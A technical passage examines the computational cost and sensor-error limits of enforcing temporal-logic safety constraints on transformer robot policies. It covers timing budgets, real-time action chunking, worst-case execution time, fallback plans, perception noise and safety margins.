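| Automaton mask for a symbolic plan | Build the automaton | Look up the next state for each option |
| Shield | Solve the game | Look up the allowed actions |
| SafeDec | Write the formula | Predict one state per action and evaluate the formula |
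| Look-ahead with a second policy | Train the second policy | Simulate each action to the end of the horizon |
| Correction of action chunks | Design the barrier function | Solve small optimisation problems for each chunk |
| Mixed-integer predictive control | Write the constraints | Solve the planning problem again |

The steps with exponential and doubly exponential complexity are in the middle column. Once the automaton or shield is built, the robot only looks up entries in a table, though the table has to fit in its memory. Mixed-integer planning keeps its worst-case complexity at run time if the controller replans at every step, and Yüksel and Aksaray note that such programs need more computation as the formula's horizon grows.

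The division no longer holds when the rule changes during a run. RoboGuard, for example, generates a formula about people only when a person enters the map, so the software has to build the new automaton while the robot is operating. SafeDec evaluates the formula directly, so it doesn't need an automaton.

### Evaluating the formula while the robot moves

A monitor for "never enter the bedroom" stores only one number, the smallest clearance so far, and compares it with each new measurement. Time windows take slightly more work. A monitor that needs the highest value of a signal over the last 150 steps keeps a list of values. When a new value arrives, the monitor can delete every lower one, since none of them can be the maximum of a later window. Each value enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so a run of 1,000 steps takes at most 2,000 insertions and deletions, however long the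 window is. A single step can still trigger up to 150 deletions.

To evaluate a nested formula such as "eventually stay docked for 10 steps", software first has to compute the robustness of "stay docked for 10 steps" from every possible starting step. The library STLCG does this by working backwards through the signal, one step at a time. Its successor, *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), computes the values for all starting steps at once, using a mask like the one in a transformer's attention layers.

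For example, in the earlier drive to the charger, the charger's robustness at steps 0 to 3 was −0.55, −0.35, −0.15 and 0.05. The formula is $F_{[1,2]}\,\text{Charger}$, "on the charger one or two steps from now". The software copies the signal into one column per starting step and masks everything outside that column's window. It uses a padding value, $p$, for steps that haven't happened yet.

| | From step 0 | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
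|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −0.35 | masked | masked | masked |
| Step 2 | −0.15 | −0.15 | masked | masked |
| Step 3 | masked | 0.05 | 0.05 | masked |
| Step 4 | masked | masked | $p$ | $p$ |
| Step 5 | masked | masked | masked | $p$ |
| Maximum | −0.15 | 0.05 | larger of 0.05 and $p$ | $p$ |

A graphics processor (GPU) can compute all the maxima in parallel. The user must choose $p$, and during a run this choice can determine the verdict. If $p$ repeats the last value, the software treats the robot as if it will stay where it is, and the last column gives 0.05. If $p$ is a large negative number, the last column shows a violation, although the robot may still dock in time.

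In tests with six formulas and signals of up to 512 steps, masking on a GPU cut computing time by around 95 percent in JAX and 85 percent in PyTorch. On a CPU, masking was also usually faster than the step-by-step method, but for "until" it took about nine times as long in JAX. Masking needs a three-dimensional array for that operator, so memory use grows with the cube of the signal length. For "stay off the charger until you have checked the stove", with its window of 150 steps, the array has about 7.6 million entries for each of the two conditions.

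A controller often needs the value of "until" only from step 0, which takes a single pass. The software tracks the smallest value of the first condition so far, takes the smaller of that and the second condition's value at each step, and keeps the largest result. Simple checks like this can run on a CPU, leaving the GPU to the policy.

Few absolute times are available. Kapoor and colleagues optimised a 51-step trajectory on a laptop, and each gradient step took about 92 microseconds, including the robustness calculation. About a thousand such steps would fit into 100 ms.

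### A budget of 100 milliseconds

The enforcement methods from the previous sections need very different amounts of computing time on a 10 Hz controller. Yüksel and Aksaray report no running times for their look-ahead, so the table uses an assumed 0.1 ms for each simulated step, including one call to the second policy's network.

| Work | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDec's formula check | Once per time step | About 0.01 ms |
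| Look-ahead, one action after another | 6 actions × 180 steps = 1,080 simulated steps per decision | 108 ms (assumed speed) |
| Look-ahead, six actions in parallel | 180 rounds per decision | 18 ms (assumed speed) |
| Correction during generation | Up to 10 solves per chunk | Under 10 ms |
| World-model guidance | 15 guided refinement steps per chunk | About 540 ms |

Kapoor and colleagues run SafeDec's check with STLCG++, and it takes about a ten-thousandth of the control cycle, so whether this method fits the cycle depends on the policy's own running time.

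The look-ahead misses the deadline if the software simulates the actions one after another, but finishes well before it if the software simulates them in parallel. The amount of computation also falls during the run. At step 100, only 80 steps remain, so the six simulations total 480 steps. The first decision takes the most computation, but the computer can make it before the robot moves.

Software can also draw an action from the policy, simulate only that one, and draw again if it fails. This gives the same probabilities as a mask. If the policy puts 95 percent of its probability on allowed actions, this usually takes one simulation instead of six. The worst case is still six, so this reduces the average load but doesn't make the deadline easier to guarantee.

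English and colleagues correct a chunk of ten actions in three directions, which gives an optimisation problem with 30 variables. With one obstacle, the problem has ten constraints and takes less than a millisecond to solve. Each obstacle needs its own barrier values, so five obstacles would mean 50 constraints. The solver runs only when the predicted path violates the barrier condition, so it adds almost no computation when the robot is in open space.

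Guidance through a world model takes far longer. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) steers a policy towards states that resemble expert demonstrations. It does not enforce a formula, but guidance that computes robustness on a world model's predictions requires similar computation. On a workstation GPU, the policy takes 484 ms to produce 15 actions without guidance and about 1.02 s with it. Only the last 15 of 100 refinement steps use guidance, but each takes about 40 ms, compared with about 5 ms for an ordinary step. The method's own additions, which correct the world model's errors and weight its output, account for only 16 ms.

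At 10 Hz, 15 actions last 1.5 s, so guided generation can keep up if it runs while the robot executes the previous chunk. At 20 Hz, they last 0.75 s, which is too short for generation to finish. The simulated household tasks also had 0.75 s between updates, but a simulator can pause until the next actions are ready. A physical robot would run out of actions.

### The policy's own delay

Even without a check, large policies rarely finish within one control step. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, describe the delay in control steps. If the policy needs a time $\delta$ to produce a chunk and the controller sends a command every $\Delta t$, the inference delay is

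$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Their robot ran π0.5 at 50 Hz, so $\Delta t$ was 20 ms. The model took 76 ms per chunk with five refinement steps, and the local network between the robot and the computer added 10 to 20 ms. They also cite 321 ms for a version of OpenVLA, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, that other researchers had optimised for speed. These figures date from the first half of 2025. Newer chips will lower them, but *FutureRTC* (2026) expects delays to increase as models grow and move to remote computers.

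At 10 Hz, π0.5 and its network connection would use 86 to 96 ms of each 100 ms cycle if the policy ran once per command. Five corrections of up to a millisecond each might just fit into the remaining 4 to 14 ms. Chunks let the policy run less often, but the computer still has to produce the next chunk.

The simplest scheme, synchronous execution, stops the robot while the policy computes the next chunk of actions. With 25 actions per chunk at 50 Hz, π0.5 moves the robot for 500 ms, and then the robot waits for about 90 ms. These pauses also change the robot's motion in ways that the training data doesn't include. To avoid them without computing in the background, the policy would have to finish within one control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls "practically unattainable".

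Asynchronous execution starts on the next chunk while the robot still executes the current one. The difficulty is the join. The old chunk may go left around an obstacle and the new one right, so a switch halfway could send the robot straight at it. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. The first $d$ actions of the new chunk cover time that will have passed when it is ready, so the method fixes them to the old chunk's actions, which the robot will execute anyway. It then pulls the following actions towards the old chunk, less and less strongly. With $H$ actions per chunk, of which the robot executes $s$ before the next computation starts, the weight on action $i$ is

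$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d,\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s,\\[4pt] 0 & i \ge H-s, \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

For $H = 50$, $s = 25$ and $d = 6$, the first six actions have a weight of 1. The weight is 0.88 for the seventh action, 0.19 for the 16th and nearly zero for the 25th, where the old chunk ends. The last 25 actions are free.

The extra calculation raised π0.5's time per chunk from 76 to 97 ms. In 480 trials on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle and folding laundry, real-time chunking worked just as well when Black and colleagues added 200 ms of delay. Synchronous execution slowed steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks, another common way to smooth the join between them, made the arms shake so much with 100 ms of added delay that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

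The method needs chunks of at least $2d$ actions. The first $d$ are out of date by the time the computer finishes the chunk, and the robot needs another $d$ to execute while the computer produces the next one. With world-model guidance, $d$ is 10 at 10 Hz, so a chunk needs at least 20 actions, but it has only 15. The computer produces enough actions per second, but 10 of the 15 are out of date on arrival, so the robot would have to pause between chunks or execute actions later than planned.

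### Checking the actions that are still open

Asynchronous execution also changes what a safety check has to examine. The new chunk takes effect only after the robot has executed $d$ more actions from the old one, so the simulation must start from the state the robot will have reached by then:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t),\quad \hat{x}_{t+2} = f(\hat{x}_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),\quad \dots,\quad \hat{x}_{t+d} = f(\hat{x}_{t+d-1}, a_{t+d-1}).$$

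A gripper moving at 20 cm per second travels 2.3 cm in the 117 ms that π0.5 may need with real-time chunking and network delay. A check that starts from the gripper's position before that delay would be off by more than twice the 1 cm safety margin that English and colleagues use.

The optimiser would also have to set their correction to zero for any action whose time has already passed. In the earlier example, the correction moved the gripper 5 cm to the left through ten shifts of 0.5 cm. Without this change, if the first four actions are already in the past, the robot executes only the other six shifts and ends up 2 cm short. With the first four shifts set to zero, the other six become 0.83 cm each.

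If a new image shows that the fixed actions themselves are unsafe, no correction to the new chunk can help. The software must be allowed to interrupt the old chunk with a stop or a backup controller that acts faster than the policy. Real-time chunking also pulls the open actions towards the old chunk, which may be unsafe. A safety correction should therefore come after that pull, or at least override it.

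### Why the average time is not enough

A 10 Hz controller makes 36,000 decisions per hour. If a check takes 20 ms on average and finishes within 100 ms in 99.9 percent of cases, it is late 36 times an hour. The late checks are unlikely to be spread evenly. An optimiser has the most work when several obstacles are close and the policy's action chunk runs into them, so delays tend to occur when the check matters most.

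A hard timing guarantee requires the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on the running time for every permitted input and hardware state. The longest time measured in a test may underestimate it, since another input or a busy processor could take longer. Engineers can derive this limit for short programs on simple processors by counting the instructions on the longest path through the code. This method is hardly practical for a large transformer on a shared GPU.

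A typical problem case is the solver in English and colleagues' method, which repeatedly refines a trial solution until it is accurate enough. Because the problem it solves is nonlinear, the published method does not limit the number of repetitions. An engineer can impose a limit, but the solver may then stop at a chunk that still violates the constraints. The software would have to recheck the barrier conditions, which is quick, and reject the chunk if any fails.

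Some checks have a fixed cost by design. AEGIS corrects a single action subject to one constraint on the gripper's velocity. If that constraint has the linear form $g^\top u \ge b$, and there are no other limits on the action, the closest acceptable action is

$$u = u_{\text{VLA}} + \frac{\max(0,\; b - g^\top u_{\text{VLA}})}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

This takes the same few operations every time. SafeDec's predictions and the look-ahead's simulations also have a known maximum number of steps, provided the motion model takes a fixed time. A mask may therefore be easier to certify than a more sophisticated optimiser.

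Real-time chunking forecasts each delay as the longest of several recent ones. This is sensible for smooth motion, but it does not bound the actual delay. If a computation takes longer than forecast, the robot continues with the old chunk and then switches to the new one at an action that the method tied only loosely to the old motion. If the delay is long enough, the old chunk runs out of actions before the new one is ready.

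### What the robot does when the check is late

The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does when the check misses its deadline. Sending the unchecked action gives up the guarantee, and so does repeating the last command, because a robot that receives "forward at 1 m/s" again will keep driving. Stopping works for a slow wheeled robot among fixed zones, but a drone in flight cannot switch off its motors, and a robot that stops may fail to dock in time.

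Stopping also takes room. The earlier barrier function subtracted the braking distance from the distance to the zone. If up to $\tau$ seconds can pass between a measurement and the moment the brakes act on it, the robot needs

$$B = d_{\text{zone}} - \frac{v^2}{2a} - v\,\tau \;\ge\; 0.$$

A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop before the zone, and a delay $\tau$ of 0.2 s before braking increases this to 0.7 m. If $\tau$ has no upper limit, no fixed distance is enough.

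Yüksel and Aksaray's method already produces a good fallback for late checks. When an action passes the check, the software has just used the second policy to simulate a complete continuation that satisfies the formula. It can store this continuation, which is at most 180 actions long, and the robot can execute the next stored action if the next check is late. Under the proof's assumptions, the rest of the stored plan still satisfies the formula, so the guarantee holds even if every later check is late. In that case, the robot would dock on time but probably never find the alarm clock. The published algorithm does not include this fallback, but the same proof covers it.

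The stored plan has to reach the motors without waiting for the slow software. A small program with its own timer, preferably running on a separate processor, can hold the plan and send the next stored action whenever no approved action arrives in time. Only this program then needs a proven worst-case execution time.

### Acting on old images

A check can meet every deadline and still use old information. In Logic-VLA's tests, Wang and colleagues let the simulated drone execute 40 actions at 10 Hz, which takes 4 s, before the policy received new images. In that time, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s could start up to 9.6 m apart and collide before the next images arrive.

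If the robot executes $s$ actions from each chunk and the inference delay is $d$ steps of length $\Delta t$, the image used to compute an action is between $d\,\Delta t$ and almost $(d+s)\,\Delta t$ old when the action runs. With 25 actions executed per chunk at 50 Hz and a delay of six steps, that is 0.12 to 0.6 s, or 12 to 60 cm of travel at 1 m/s.

How much this delay matters depends on the rule. The bedroom doesn't move, so a check for "never enter the bedroom" needs the robot's current position but no new image. Software can measure that position every 0.1 s and interrupt the chunk if necessary, even while the policy is using an image that is 3 s old. A rule about a person or a moving charger also needs fresh measurements of that object. If they arrive only with the policy's next image, checking more often against the same old position doesn't help.

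Shorter chunks give the policy newer images but require more computation. If Logic-VLA took in a new image after five actions instead of 40, it would run eight times as often, once every 0.5 s. A computer that produces a chunk in about 100 ms is fast enough for this, and the robot would travel 0.5 m between images. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, Black and colleagues found that real-time chunking succeeded more often when the robot executed fewer actions per chunk. However, frequent switching can make the motion jerky if the chunks don't join smoothly, so shortening them may require changing how the robot moves from one to the next.

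## Sensor noise and perception error

Measurements can be wrong even when they arrive on time. A robot estimates its position from cameras, wheel sensors or laser scans, so checking that estimate verifies only the estimated path. The true path may be a few centimetres away or in a different room. If the error is small and an engineer can bound it, a large enough robustness value guarantees that the true path also satisfies the constraint.

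### Robustness as an error margin

Suppose the measured trajectory has robustness $r > 0$, and the true trajectory is less than $r$ away from it at every moment. If the predicates measure distances to regions, the true trajectory also satisfies the formula, as Fainekos and Pappas proved for metric temporal logic, which adds time windows to LTL. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) gives the corresponding result for STL.

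The rule "always stay outside $R$" shows why. Let $x_t$ be the measured position, $y_t$ the true one, and $d(p,R)$ the distance from a point $p$ to the region. Robustness $r$ means that $d(x_t,R) \ge r$ at every step. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(y_t,R) \;\ge\; d(x_t,R) - \|x_t-y_t\| \;>\; r - r = 0,$$

so the true position is outside $R$ at every step. The other operators don't magnify the error, because a minimum or maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the number that changes most.

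The same argument works for violations. If the error is at most $e$, a monitor can report "satisfied" when $\rho > e$ and "violated" when $\rho < -e$, but it can't decide in between. The earlier drive past the bedroom had a robustness of 0.05 m, so it provably satisfied the rule if the position error was at most 4 cm. With an error of up to 10 cm, the robot certainly avoided the bedroom, because it stayed at least 30 cm away, but it may have missed the charger.

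*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) extends the idea from distances to other predicates that change at a limited rate. If an error of one unit changes each predicate by at most $L$, the formula tolerates errors below $r/L$. The braking condition from earlier, $d - v^2/2a$, depends on speed as well as distance. If the speedometer shows 1 m/s but the robot is moving at 1.1 m/s, it needs 0.605 m to stop instead of 0.5 m, so the 0.1 m/s error uses up 10.5 cm of margin.

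### Enlarging zones and shrinking goals

An engineer can build the margin into the map instead of the formula. The enlarged zone contains every point within $e$ of the original:

$$R_e = \{p : d(p,R) \le e\}.$$

If the measured position stays outside $R_e$ and the error never exceeds $e$, the robot stays outside $R$. Goal regions have to shrink by $e$. With an error of up to 10 cm, the charger's radius of 25 cm becomes 15 cm. The earlier drive ended 20 cm from the centre, so the robot would have to make one more move before its measured position could confirm that it had docked. If the error can reach 25 cm, no measured position can confirm docking.

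Some regions need both an enlarged and a shrunken disc. Under the rule "stay off the charger until you have checked the stove, then dock", the charger is first a forbidden zone and then a goal, so the software has to use the enlarged disc before the stove check and the shrunken one afterwards.

A "no return" rule allows only a small margin. If the robot moves 0.2 m per step, its last position inside the region and its first position outside are at most 0.2 m apart, so at least one of them is within 0.1 m of the boundary. Once the robot has spent a few steps inside, its robustness on leaving therefore cannot exceed 0.1 m, whatever path it takes.

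Robustness can also understate the real margin. Fainekos and Pappas show that the value is exact for satisfied formulas built only from "and" and "always", but that "or" can make it too small. This affects SafeDec's geofence rule, which requires the robot to be in at least one permitted region. Suppose two permitted rooms share a boundary line in a doorway. A robot on that line has zero distance to the edge of both rooms, so its robustness is zero even if the nearest forbidden place is metres away. Software that requires a margin of 10 cm would never let it cross. Merging the two rooms into one region before computing the distance avoids this.

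### How small risks add up

Many position errors have no firm limit. A common model is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ describes the typical size of the error. If the measured position is exactly $k$ standard deviations from a straight boundary, the probability that the robot is really on the wrong side is

$$p_k = 1 - \Phi(k),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $k = 2$ this is 2.3 percent.

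The risk from one check at that distance may be acceptable, but a robot that drives along the edge of its margin takes that risk again at every step. The probability of at least one hidden violation in $N$ checks is at most $N p_k$, whether or not the errors are independent. The table assumes 100 checks and $\sigma = 5$ cm.

| Margin | Risk at one check | Upper limit over 100 checks | If the errors are independent |
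|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ = 10 cm | 2.3% | None below 100% | 90% |
| 3σ = 15 cm | 0.135% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| 4σ = 20 cm | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Errors in successive measurements are rarely independent. If the whole error were one constant offset, the risk at 2σ would be 2.3 percent for 100 checks along a straight boundary, the same as for one check. The real risk is usually between that figure and the upper limit, and the upper limit is the safe one to use when nobody has measured how the errors are related.

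To keep the total risk below 1 percent, a robot needs a margin of 3.7σ for 100 checks and about 5σ for the 36,000 checks that a 10 Hz controller makes in an hour. That small increase is enough only if the Gaussian model is accurate for errors that occur less than once in a million measurements, and I doubt that many localisation systems have errors that fit the model even roughly at that level. A margin taken from recorded errors, for instance by conformal prediction, at least doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

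Margins also take up space. A robot 0.6 m wide in a doorway 0.9 m wide has 0.15 m of clearance on each side. With $\sigma = 5$ cm, a 3σ margin uses all of it, so the robot would have to follow the centre line exactly. At 4σ the enlarged walls overlap and the doorway disappears from the map. The allowance for motion between samples comes out of the same clearance. The simple rule from earlier reserves 0.1 m for moves of 0.2 m, which leaves 5 cm for sensor error, so a 3σ margin fits only if $\sigma$ is below 1.7 cm. Checking extra points along each move would use less of the clearance.

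A margin that varies with $\sigma$ can cause trouble even in open space. If the position estimate suddenly becomes less certain, the zone may grow to cover a robot that was safely outside it. Every action then appears to break the rule, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the robot stops, backs away or looks for a landmark.

### Constant offsets and random errors

A monitor can use a smaller margin if it knows which errors repeat. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, follow the measurement standard ISO 5725 and split each error in two:

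$$m_t = x_t + \Delta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad |\Delta| \le \delta, \quad |\varepsilon_t| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $m_t$ is the measurement and $x_t$ is the true value. The offset $\Delta$ is unknown but stays the same for the whole run, while $\varepsilon_t$ varies from one time step to the next.

In one example, a warehouse robot on rails calculates its position by adding up the distances it has driven. Each distance has an offset of up to 0.9 units and a random error of up to 0.1. After five moves to the right, the position could be wrong by 5 units. If the robot then makes five moves back, the offsets cancel and only the ten random errors remain, for a total of at most 1 unit. Ordinary interval arithmetic adds the offsets in both directions and gives an error bound of 10 units. The monitoring language RLola avoids this by representing each error as a symbol, so that equal terms cancel. For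 a broad class of rules, it can merge the symbols as it runs, which keeps its memory use constant.

The example monitor is still unsuitable for a hard guarantee because it raises an alarm only when more than 65 percent of the robot's possible positions are beyond the limit. If the limit is 5 and the robot is somewhere between 4.4 and 5.4, only 40 percent of the range is beyond the limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. A hard guarantee requires an alarm as soon as any part of the range crosses the limit.

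Finkbeiner and colleagues also analyse complete recordings with a constraint solver, which looks for a single offset and a set of random errors that would explain the whole run without a violation. In one run, an early measurement was compatible with the rule only if the offset was positive, but a later measurement contradicted a positive offset. The solver therefore proved a violation that the live monitor had missed. Finding an explanation without a violation doesn't prove that the run was safe. To prove that, the solver would have to search for an explanation in which the robot breaks the rule and find none.

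The solver's extra precision takes time. Its running time seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the recording, while the live monitor's grew in proportion to it. The solver did not finish within an hour on about 5,500 events from a real car journey. Noise matters little until a value is close to its limit, as it was on this journey. The rule allowed speeds above 145 km/h for at most 3 percent of motorway driving, and the car had often driven at around 140 km/h, so even small errors could make the live monitor reject a valid trip.

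### Planning with uncertainty

So far the margin has depended only on the sensor, but a robot can often reduce its uncertainty by moving to get a better view. To plan for this, the planner works in belief space, where it tracks a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions (a belief) instead of a single position. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes several temporal logics for such planning. Risk STL (2020) replaces ordinary predicates with conditions on risk.

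One such condition is a chance constraint, which requires a predicate to hold with a probability of at least $1-\tau$. Suppose the robot must stay on one side of a straight wall, written $n^\top x \ge D$, where $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points away from the wall. If the belief is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which records the size of the errors in each direction, the constraint becomes

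$$n^\top\mu - D \;\ge\; z_\tau\,\sqrt{n^\top\Sigma\,n}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation in the direction of the wall, and $z_\tau$ is the number of standard deviations for the chosen risk, such as 2 for a risk of 2.3 percent. A chance constraint therefore enlarges the zone by a margin that changes with the robot's uncertainty.

*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) describes the belief by its precision, which in one dimension is $1/\sigma^2$. The effect of a measurement is then easy to calculate, because precisions add. Suppose a robot with $\sigma = 20$ cm wants to pass through the doorway with 15 cm of clearance per side. Its camera measurements have a standard deviation of 1 m in the dark and 10 cm in good light. The results below ignore errors from the motion itself.

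| Measurements | Precision (per m²) | σ | 2σ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| One in the dark | 25 + 1 = 26 | 19.6 cm | 39 cm |
| One in good light | 25 + 100 = 125 | 8.9 cm | 18 cm |
| Two in good light | 25 + 200 = 225 | 6.7 cm | 13 cm |

Two measurements in the light make the doorway passable. The planner can find such a detour without an instruction to explore, because the detour makes the formula satisfiable.

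Han and colleagues turn the search for a plan into a mixed-integer program that is convex once the binary variables are fixed. They prove that this method finds the best plan whenever one exists, assuming linear motion and Gaussian noise. Earlier work used gradient-based optimisation, which can get stuck on a poor plan or fail to find one. Han and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated robot in a plane with light and dark areas.

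In the first task, the robot had to avoid two obstacles and reach one of two goals within 15 steps. Its initial uncertainty was too high for it to pass through the narrow gap between the obstacles, so it first visited a light to reduce that uncertainty, then drove through the gap to the farther goal, which was also lit. In the second task, it had to stay in its starting region until its total variance fell below 0.05, move slowly while it was uncertain, and then reach a goal within 35 steps. It crept towards the brighter part of the region for 13 steps before it was certain enough to speed up.

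| Task | Method | First valid plan | Total time | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles and two goals | Mixed-integer | 2.1 s | 83.0 s | 0.146 |
| Obstacles and two goals | Gradient-based, best of 8 starts | Not reported | 170.1 s | 0.129 |
| Wait until certain | Mixed-integer | 1.9 s | 5.6 s | 0.0047 |
| Wait until certain | Gradient-based, best of 8 starts | None found | 204.1 s | −0.057 |

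These times are acceptable for planning before the robot sets off, but too long for a check every 100 ms. The plan also assumes that each future measurement will match its prediction. Real measurements will differ, so the robot would have to update its plan on the way. The reported robustness was computed from the calculated beliefs, and the experiments did not count how often a robot with random sensor errors broke the rule.

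The risk level $\tau$ applies to each condition at each moment. In the first task, two obstacles and 16 moments give 32 conditions. Keeping the total risk of entering an obstacle below 1 percent, when the individual risks are added, requires a $\tau$ of about 0.03 percent, which means a margin of 3.4σ.

None of these planners is a transformer. A mask on a transformer policy could use the same variable margin, but a one-step mask would only stop the robot at the doorway. If the second policy in Yüksel and Aksaray's look-ahead planned in belief space, the simulations would include the detour to the light, and the software could keep that detour available while the transformer pursued its task.

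### Errors that no margin covers

Every calculation so far assumes that the robot knows what is around it and roughly where it is. If the detector misses a glass vase, the software has no zone to enlarge. If the detector labels the vase as a plastic bottle, the software doesn't apply its rule about fragile objects, and the computed robustness looks excellent. If two corridors look alike, the robot may place itself in the wrong one, 5 m from its true position, while reporting a standard deviation of 5 cm. That is an error of 100 standard deviations, which has essentially zero probability under the Gaussian model.

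Such errors need their own share of the allowed risk. If a detector has an independent 2 percent chance of missing each obstacle and the route passes ten obstacles, the probability of missing at least one is about 18 percent. Widening the margin around the detected obstacles doesn't reduce that probability. Taking more images helps if the errors are independent from one image to the next, but a camera that cannot detect glass will miss the same glass door every time. In that case, it is more useful to add a second type of sensor or treat unobserved space as occupied. To guard against a lost position estimate, the robot needs to compare the estimate with independent evidence, such as a marker on the wall, and stop if they disagree.

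Rules about uncertainty, such as "stay here until the variance is below 0.05", don't solve the problem of perception error because they use the variance that the estimator reports. An overconfident estimator can report a variance below the threshold even when its estimate is wrong.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoid converting images to labelled objects and coordinates, a step they describe as often brittle. Their monitor evaluates temporal formulas directly on embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes from sensor data. Its verdicts agreed closely with the true ones in several robot manipulation environments. The method is useful where nobody can write a predicate in coordinates, but agreement in tests does not bound the error. The distance between two embeddings also has no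 fixed relation to centimetres, so the margin theorem does not guarantee any physical clearance here.

### What the published guarantees take as given

The main enforcement methods for transformer policies leave almost no room for sensing errors.

| Method | What the check needs | Source in the tests | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDec's hard version (Kapoor and colleagues) | Robot position, region coordinates | Simulator | None |
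| Look-ahead (Yüksel and Aksaray) | Robot position, floor plan, regions in the formula | Simulator | None |
| Correction during generation (English and colleagues) | Gripper position, obstacle positions and sizes | Simulator | 1 cm |

The perfect satisfaction rates of the first two methods therefore don't show what would happen with a real localisation system. SafeDec's noise test disturbed the motion, not the position measurement. English and colleagues used exact obstacle data to study control separately from perception, and they name perception-based constraints as an important next step. On a real robot, their 1 cm margin would have to cover errors in the obstacle's position, its size and the gripper's position, but their approximate distance formula can already use up most of it. AEGIS uses cameras, but its theorem assumes correct detection.

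The software can easily add a margin to the look-ahead by accepting an action only if the simulated trajectory has a robustness above $e$ instead of above zero. But the proof that an allowed action always remains also assumes that the next measured state matches the predicted one. Measurement noise makes them differ even if the robot moves exactly as predicted.

After one forward move at step 120, the robot needs 28 more moves to reach the charger and has 29 left. If the next measurement places it 30 cm too far back, the software calculates that it needs 30 moves and rejects every action, although the robot is on time. An error in the other direction is worse, because the software may let the robot keep searching for the alarm clock when it should already be driving to the charger. The check therefore needs spare time as well as spare distance. With moves of 0.2 m and a position error of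 up to 30 cm, the robot needs to set off at least two moves earlier.

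## Errors in the motion model and in predictions of other agents

Even a robot that knows its exact position can mispredict where its next action will take it, because its wheels may slip. It can also mispredict the movements of other agents, such as people in a corridor who turn round without warning. Every method that masks or corrects actions depends on these predictions, so a wrong prediction can lead the robot to break a rule even when the check itself works perfectly.

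### One centimetre per step

To test SafeDec with an inaccurate motion model, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors to the simulated motion. At every time step, the errors were about 0.01 m in position (5 percent of a forward move) and 1° in heading (3.3 percent of a 30° turn). The researchers describe the drop in the satisfaction rate as "relatively small" for all three policies and conclude that SafeDec copes well with "significant per-step disturbances".

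"Significant" overstates the size of these errors. SafeDec predicts a single step and then reads the robot's true position from the simulator, so the errors do not accumulate. A heading error of 1° shifts the end of a 0.2 m move sideways by only 3.5 mm. The robot therefore lands about a centimetre from the predicted position and can break the rule only if that position was already within a few centimetres of a boundary.

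A rough calculation shows how rarely this happens. Suppose the robot drives straight at a forbidden zone and the mask stops it at the last allowed position. The predicted distance $d$ from that position to the zone can be anything between 0 and 20 cm. With a position error $\varepsilon$ that has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 cm, the probability that the robot ends up inside is

$$\frac{1}{20}\int_0^{20} P(\varepsilon > d)\,\mathrm{d}d \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma}{20\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; 2\%.$$

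One such approach per run would lower the satisfaction rate from 100 to 98 percent, and most of the violations would be less than a centimetre deep. Any one-step mask should do about as well with noise this mild, and a margin of 4 cm would prevent almost all of these violations.

The noise in this test also changes at every step and averages to zero, whereas a worn wheel or a thick carpet shortens every move. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a task where a robot must find and pick up objects. They multiplied each movement by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10 percent, either redrawn at every step or fixed for the whole run. The table shows the average safety cost.

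| Method | No errors | New error at each step | Same error all run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.63 | 3.94 | 4.72 |
| Decoder inspired by SafeDec | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| VICS-G | 3.15 | 3.79 | 4.27 |
| VICS-G with motion feedback | 3.53 | 3.37 | 3.92 |

Persistent errors did more harm than changing ones for all four methods, although some of these differences could be due to chance. The motion feedback in the last row compares the previous command with the movement that followed and penalizes actions that would repeat a failure. It reduced the cost of VICS-G by 9.7 percent across the two noisy conditions, but the confidence interval included zero, so the benefit is uncertain.

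### How a long prediction drifts

The look-ahead method simulates up to 180 steps, and over that distance small heading errors become large position errors. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the heading error at step $k$, in radians, and $\ell = 0.2$ m the length of a move. The first error tilts all $n$ moves of a straight drive, the second tilts $n-1$ of them, and so on. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sideways error and its standard deviation are

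$$y_n \approx \ell\sum_{k=1}^{n}(n-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(y_n) \approx \ell\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}}.$$

The table uses the noise from SafeDec's test and gives standard deviations.

| Steps | Distance driven | Heading error | Sideways error from heading | Error from position noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 1° | 0.3 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 2 m | 3.2° | 7 cm | 3 cm |
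| 30 | 6 m | 5.5° | 34 cm | 5 cm |
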